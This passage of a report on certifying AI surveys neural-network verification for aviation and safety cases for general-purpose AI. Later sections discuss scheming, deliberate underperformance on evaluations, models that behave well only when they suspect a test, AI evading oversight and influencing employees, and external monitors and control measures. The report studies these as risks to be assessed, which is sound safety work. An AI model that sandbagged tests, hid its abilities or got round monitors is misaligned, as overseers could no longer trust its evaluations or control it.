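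Publication would not give the runway system a route to approval. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it stops at Level C. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard. The committee presents this limit as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The available texts therefore fit the trial system unevenly:

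| Text | Status in late 2026 | Coverage of the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, with EASA's responses to comments pending in September | Only the version in which a person works with the AI |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed guidance, after consultation | Both versions |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Neither, because both are Level A |
| Overarching Properties | Research, with no official standing | Both, if the FAA accepted the arguments |

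The FAA has proceeded case by case. Its 2024 AI roadmap favours existing standards where they fit, and applicants must agree with the agency on how to cover what they leave out. The hybrid approach of Paul and colleagues likewise uses conventional standards for most of the aircraft and a special argument for the network.

This lets applicants fit the evidence to the system and lets the FAA avoid setting detailed rules before anyone has much experience with them. But each project team must judge an unfamiliar argument without a settled standard to compare it with, and the 737 MAX showed the danger when FAA engineers know too little about a new function. European applicants can see the likely objectives in advance, though nobody yet knows how to meet some of them. Another FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*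 (2026), found uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence and recommended new standards specific to AI.

### What proofs about networks can establish

Researchers have been able to prove some properties of neural networks for about a decade. A typical property has the form

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example that if another aircraft approaches from the left, the network should choose a right turn. A proof of this covers every position, speed and angle in X.

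The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones from the family meant to succeed TCAS II. Its designers calculated the best advice for each encounter and stored the results in tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw results at hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Even a version of the horizontal table with about 1/180 as many entries exceeds two gigabytes. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the tables.

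In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their program Reluplex to check early ACAS Xu networks against ten properties. The networks consist of units that each output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve easily. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs. The runway network's 32 hidden units, if they are of this kind, allow up to about 4 billion combinations, and a network with 300 allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

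Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the computation needed for a full proof with Reluplex still grows exponentially with network size. Other methods replace exact calculations with estimates guaranteed to include every possible output. These run faster but may fail to prove a property that is true. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks. This limit also affected the runway system, because the Stanford researchers shrank their images partly to suit Marabou, a later verification tool.

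Proving ten properties still leaves most of a network's behaviour unspecified. Unlike most learned components, ACAS Xu has a table with the right answer for every listed situation, and Christensen and colleagues take advantage of this. They worked with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They ran their networks on every table entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong in a smaller table, which they call a safety net. In operation, the program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

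| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | About 2.2 million | About 36 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table in every listed situation, however poor the network is. A worse network only requires a larger safety net. This restores something close to the usual claim that the implementation is correct, because the table is a specification that covers each case.

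However, the check doesn't show that the program's answer is right for positions between the listed ones. Real aircraft are seldom exactly at a listed position, so the program has to use the nearest one. The formal proofs for an earlier safety net covered whole regions instead of points, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before their closest approach. The simplified horizontal system also fixes both speeds. A comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations in each part of the table, more than 20,000 times as many as in the simplified system.

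Christensen and colleagues also compared their method with EASA's objectives. Issue 02 calls for a quantified bound on the generalisation gap, and an exhaustive check makes that gap zero across the listed situations. The proposed third issue splits this objective into one bound before training and one after. The exhaustive check satisfies only the second, because the statistical bounds available before training are still too loose for large networks.

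Matching the table doesn't show that the table's advice is safe, and a single correct turn doesn't show that a series of turns will avoid a collision. Other researchers have proved avoidance properties for whole encounters in the simplified systems, but their proofs depend on a model of how the aircraft move. A certifier would still need evidence that real aircraft and pilots behave as the model assumes.

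### Local robustness and the missing conditions

The runway system has no table to check against. Even if each of its 128 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible images, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones a real runway could produce. Engineers can instead prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image cause only small changes in the answer. For an image x₀, the property is

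if every pixel of x is within ε of x₀, then |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ

with ε as the permitted change in brightness and δ as the permitted change in position or heading.

This proof is useful evidence against the robustness failure in the hazard assessment. If slight sensor noise could change the estimated heading by 20 degrees, the proof would fail and developers would know to correct the network. But the property compares the network's outputs only with each other, not with the aircraft's actual position or heading, so a network that reports "on the centreline" for every image would satisfy it. Similarly, if N(x₀) is wrong by 10 metres, a proof can confirm that the estimate stays wrong by about 10 metres on all similar images.

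Proving robustness around every training image does not help either. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. Each proof then covers at most a tenth of the range of each pixel, or 10⁻¹²⁸ of all possible images, and 179,327 proofs together cover less than 10⁻¹²². Most of the remaining images look nothing like a runway, so the low coverage alone is little evidence of a problem. But the remaining images also include runways in conditions that nobody photographed. The afternoon network could be robust around each of its 44,879 training images and still have an error of 68.9 at night, because a night image differs from an afternoon one by more than a small change in each pixel.

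Engineers can extend the proofs to larger changes if they can describe those changes mathematically. They might prove that the answer stays accurate when the whole image darkens by up to half, or when the camera tilts by up to three degrees. But they must first think of each change and decide how large it can be. A proof about darkness and tilt would not reveal that they had overlooked standing water, tyre marks or a second painted line left over from construction work. These are triggering conditions as defined in ISO 21448, and people find them through hazard analysis, trials at other runways and service records.

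The input filter cannot fill the gap by itself, because it also needs a description of what counts as normal. If its designers define normal as similar to the training data, the filter may accept images of a wet runway with familiar brightness patterns and reject images from a new camera that pose no danger. A certifier could test the filter on images of runways and weather that the developers never saw, and count both kinds of mistake.

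## Safety arguments for general-purpose AI systems

The runway network does one task, and anyone could check its answers with a tape measure. General-purpose AI systems are not limited to a particular task. The core of such a system is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. The same model may answer a medical question, write a company's software, or work as an agent, which means carrying out a long series of steps on a computer by itself.

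Analysts support the design claim by listing hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), by Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, explains that the hazards of a general-purpose system depend on what people use it for. A sentence that gives the wrong drug dose is harmless in a short story but could kill somebody in a hospital. The developer doesn't know how the system will be used, so nobody can write down W, the facts about the world that the safety argument relies on.

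The implementation claim needs a specification S, but most tasks people give these systems don't have one. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people doing office work with AI often recognise a correct result only when they see it. They also point out that a system's abilities can cause harm, as well as its failures. For example, a model could cause harm by correctly explaining how to make a biological weapon.

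Some developers have therefore tried to make a narrower claim, that a model isn't capable of causing a particular kind of harm. They can argue for this without specifying good behaviour.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Let H be severe harm through scheming, T the stealth of the most skilled humans, and A situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what one is and of one's circumstances. The argument is then

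H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

and therefore not H. The logic is valid, so everything depends on the premises and on what the words mean.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. Together they then built their own model of the system, worked out four routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. Leveson had wanted reviewers to work in this adversarial way.

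The reviewers could not tell which system or deployment the safety case covered. "The AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few research teams, or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The case did not define severe harm either, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

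The reviewers also found no criticality class in DeepMind's safety case. Without an equivalent of aviation's assurance levels, nobody can say whether the evidence was enough. The reviewers therefore estimated the criticality themselves, using the three factors that carmakers use. Severity was high by definition, exposure could be high if Google used the model widely, and controllability was uncertain because the model might get around oversight. They concluded that the case needed the rigour of a highly critical system.

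The case also did not state which observations would make it invalid. According to the model card, the summary published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. But developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities in question, because a model that understands its situation makes a better product. The reviewers wanted something like the in-service measurements that UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles.

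The premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth also looked weak, and DeepMind had supported it with little more than a comparison to human employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent out four million orders in 45 minutes. Both events were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but a scheming model could do similar damage with one change that looked like an ordinary mistake.

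The reviewers weighed the test results using a principle from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) that evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the chosen tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use.

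Bloomfield helped invent the method the reviewers used to assess the case, which may have made them stricter about the case's form. They also didn't know whether the missing documents existed, or whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions. They found that the published argument could not justify a decision to deploy, and they consider its gaps typical of the field.

### Assessing what the decision-maker understands

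Language models can now draft safety cases, so a company could submit a polished one that none of its staff understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that whoever approves a system should also state what they understand about it, in a form that others can test.

The proposal adds two documents to the safety case. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the available analysis is good enough for this decision, including why its simplifications are close enough to the truth. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to reason about, explain, challenge and revise each of these, and predict how it would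 change.

The statement lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on each item. A chief executive may not know how an evaluation works internally, which doesn't matter if the decision depends only on the result. If the decision depends on something the executive doesn't understand, the executive must learn it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

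Four people tried this over 12 weeks on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software. Losses from faulty code must stay below $10 million, and the risk of physical harm must be very low.

The team first tried to use DeepMind's safety case as evidence for a bought-in component, much as an aircraft maker might do with an operating system. But the case covered only Google's internal use, under Google's oversight. The earlier reviewers had also defined severe harm as starting at $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, so an agent could have caused a $50 million loss without contradicting the case.

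So the team limited the agent to product development. It also widened the system under analysis to include how RobotCorp develops software and the robots' surroundings, which gave it places to add controls. It still had little evidence that the controls would work, and it eventually changed the decision from deploying the agent to paying for more controls and evidence. A comparison with British guidance on insider threats also revealed hazards the team had missed, such as an AI that influences employees.

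The exercise suggests that the questions can improve a design, at least when the people asking them include the method's inventors. It provides no evidence that the tests of understanding work, because the team wrote them but nobody took them. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what would justify trusting the whole chain of people in a large company, where the chief executive may rely on the technical director, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

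### The surrounding system and the model

RobotCorp's team made progress by changing the system around the model, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby recommend generally. They contrast "safe AI", the attempt to make a model trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and check it from outside. Suppose a model plans a delivery company's routes. A short conventional program can check that no lorry is overloaded and no driver exceeds the legal hours, however the model arrived at the plan. Engineers can verify the checker's code against its specification, so the claim that the implementation is correct makes sense again for the part that safety depends on.

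Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training a model to avoid bad outputs cannot serve the same purpose, because the model's defects are individually rare but very numerous, so repairing one hardly changes the total.

One objection to relying on external checks is that in many products the model performs nearly all of the product's functions, so protection has to go inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this, since often only another AI can check the result, as with a legal brief or a large program. That considerably weakens the case for an external check, because Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument needs a backup so simple that it might be perfect. Nobody would say that of a second language model, which may also make the same mistakes as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, so a safety argument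 that uses such a checker also needs evidence of its greater reliability.

External checks are therefore convincing where checking is much simpler than doing the task. Even then, checking each part separately is not enough, because agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows. Minor failure conditions on an aircraft can similarly combine into a catastrophic one.

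### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more ambitious plan, which amounts to restoring both claims in mathematical form. It has three components:

| Component | What it does | Counterpart in the earlier notation |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain | W |
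| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable, and how likely the others may be | R |
| Verifier | Produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can check | The entailment |

If N is the AI system, the verifier has to establish either W, N ⊢ R or an upper bound on the probability that R fails. This argument does not need S, so nobody has to describe the right action in every situation, only the results to avoid.

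For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe how demand varies and how power lines heat up. The specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance per year of a line overheating. The verifier would then show that the AI's control of the grid stays within that limit, given the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory. They also accept weaker guarantees than a proof, including an estimated limit that approaches the true one with more computation. That estimate could still be too low when somebody has to act on it.

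The main difficulty is the world model, which by definition should be conservative and cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This is the long-standing requirement to consider every contingency, expressed mathematically. Engineers have good models of power lines, but a model of a general-purpose assistant's effects would have to include how millions of people react to what it tells them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such world models nearly impossible to build and call the proposal that depends on them speculative.

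The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each application. Separate definitions work for the grid, but they give up some of the generality that made the problem difficult.

The largest attempt to build any of this is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme first directed by Dalrymple at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of its projects, at Oxford, works on formal certification of AI agents. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies its work. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced a change of direction because general AI models had improved faster than expected, making it less useful to fund specialised ones.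 In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, reported in the programme's revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had moved from training AI to building tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

With those tools, AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs for human-built systems such as software, hardware and power grids, starting with cybersecurity. Anthropic's library proofs are similar work, and a sign of how much less effort proof now takes. Such work gives people better evidence about the things AI makes, but there is still no guarantee of how a general-purpose model will behave in the world. Ammann expects that as proofs become routine, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to audit carefully.

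### The theorem of October 2026

Some critics doubt that a general verifier could exist even in principle. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can always determine, in finite time and from a system's description, whether that system will keep to a fixed goal for ever.

The cargo-fire controller can illustrate the proof. Suppose that somebody adds a second program to it, P, which runs one step at a time in the background. If P ever finishes, the controller ignores its smoke detectors from then on. So

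the controller stays safe for ever ⇔ P never finishes

P could be any program, such as one that stops when it finds a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. A procedure that judged every such controller correctly would also determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

A real certifier would tell the applicant to remove P. That requirement restricts the class of systems, and the theorem no longer applies if a verifier can handle every system in the class. The seL4 proof is possible for the same reason, since it covers one kernel, which its developers wrote with proof in mind.

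Another option is to let the verifier answer "undecided". It can search for a proof of safety for an hour while also running the system to look for a failure. It answers "safe" if it finds a proof, "unsafe" if it sees a failure, and "undecided" if the hour runs out. This verifier always finishes and is never wrong, and the certifier can treat "undecided" as a refusal, though some safe systems will then be refused. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives the corresponding result for filters on a model's output. When no procedure can decide exactly which outputs a policy forbids, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

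The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time. For any fixed number of steps, a verifier can in principle run the system and observe what it does. In practice this may not help much, because Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete under finite limits, and computer scientists regard such problems as intractable in general.

Certifiers have never had a procedure that works for every design, and they don't need one, because each applicant must argue for only one design and can choose one that is easy to argue for. But restricting a general-purpose agent's design makes the agent less useful. An agent that can write and run any program is valuable because of that freedom, which also puts it in the class of systems the theorem covers.

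Li and colleagues conclude that people must arrange checks during operation, and calculate how far apart these can be. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, and the chance that a whole stretch is correct must be at least τ, the longest stretch is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, it can take 13 steps before its chance of a faultless run falls below 50 per cent, but only two if that chance must stay above 90 per cent. Checks on the agent's work need information from outside its records. An agent told to update one web service may reach a different one because of a wrong label, and its logs would look the same either way.

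### Models that suspect a test

Without a proof, developers rely mainly on tests, and the 3/n rule holds only if the test conditions resemble those in service. Engineers who tested smoke detectors in a warm laboratory could repeat the tests in the cold. But a language model may respond differently when its input looks like a test, and it's hard to make tests indistinguishable from real use.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot support a strong guarantee, partly because a system could detect features that appear only in tests, behave well whenever it finds them, and behave differently in service.

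Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it suspects it is being tested. If testers could hide every test from it, they would need about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model suspects nine tests in ten, only one in ten can reveal the problem, and the testers need about 3,000 cases.

These numbers are invented and describe the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. There is some evidence that knowing about tests can change a model's behaviour and improve its scores. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

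The problem is worse for arguments like DeepMind's, because a model with exceptional stealth would also be best able to hide it. A poor score on a stealth test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The reviewers noted that the safety case did not rule out that Gemini had deliberately underperformed.

### What regulators could require

Dalrymple and colleagues want a model's developer to bear the burden of showing that it is safe, as an aircraft maker does, once the model's risks or abilities pass some threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to examine the deployed system and its use, not just the model, and to encourage safety cases at that level. For high-risk uses, they want regulators to reward or require external monitoring, diverse components and fail-safe mechanisms.

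An aircraft maker must show compliance and sign a statement, whereas an AI developer that grants access only has to let officials examine the model for themselves. If the officials mostly test the model, they face the same doubts about test evidence as the developer. Four people working full time could match the effort of the DeepMind review in 30 days, so time is less of an obstacle than it may seem. But that review covered only one kind of risk and started from an argument the developer had already written.
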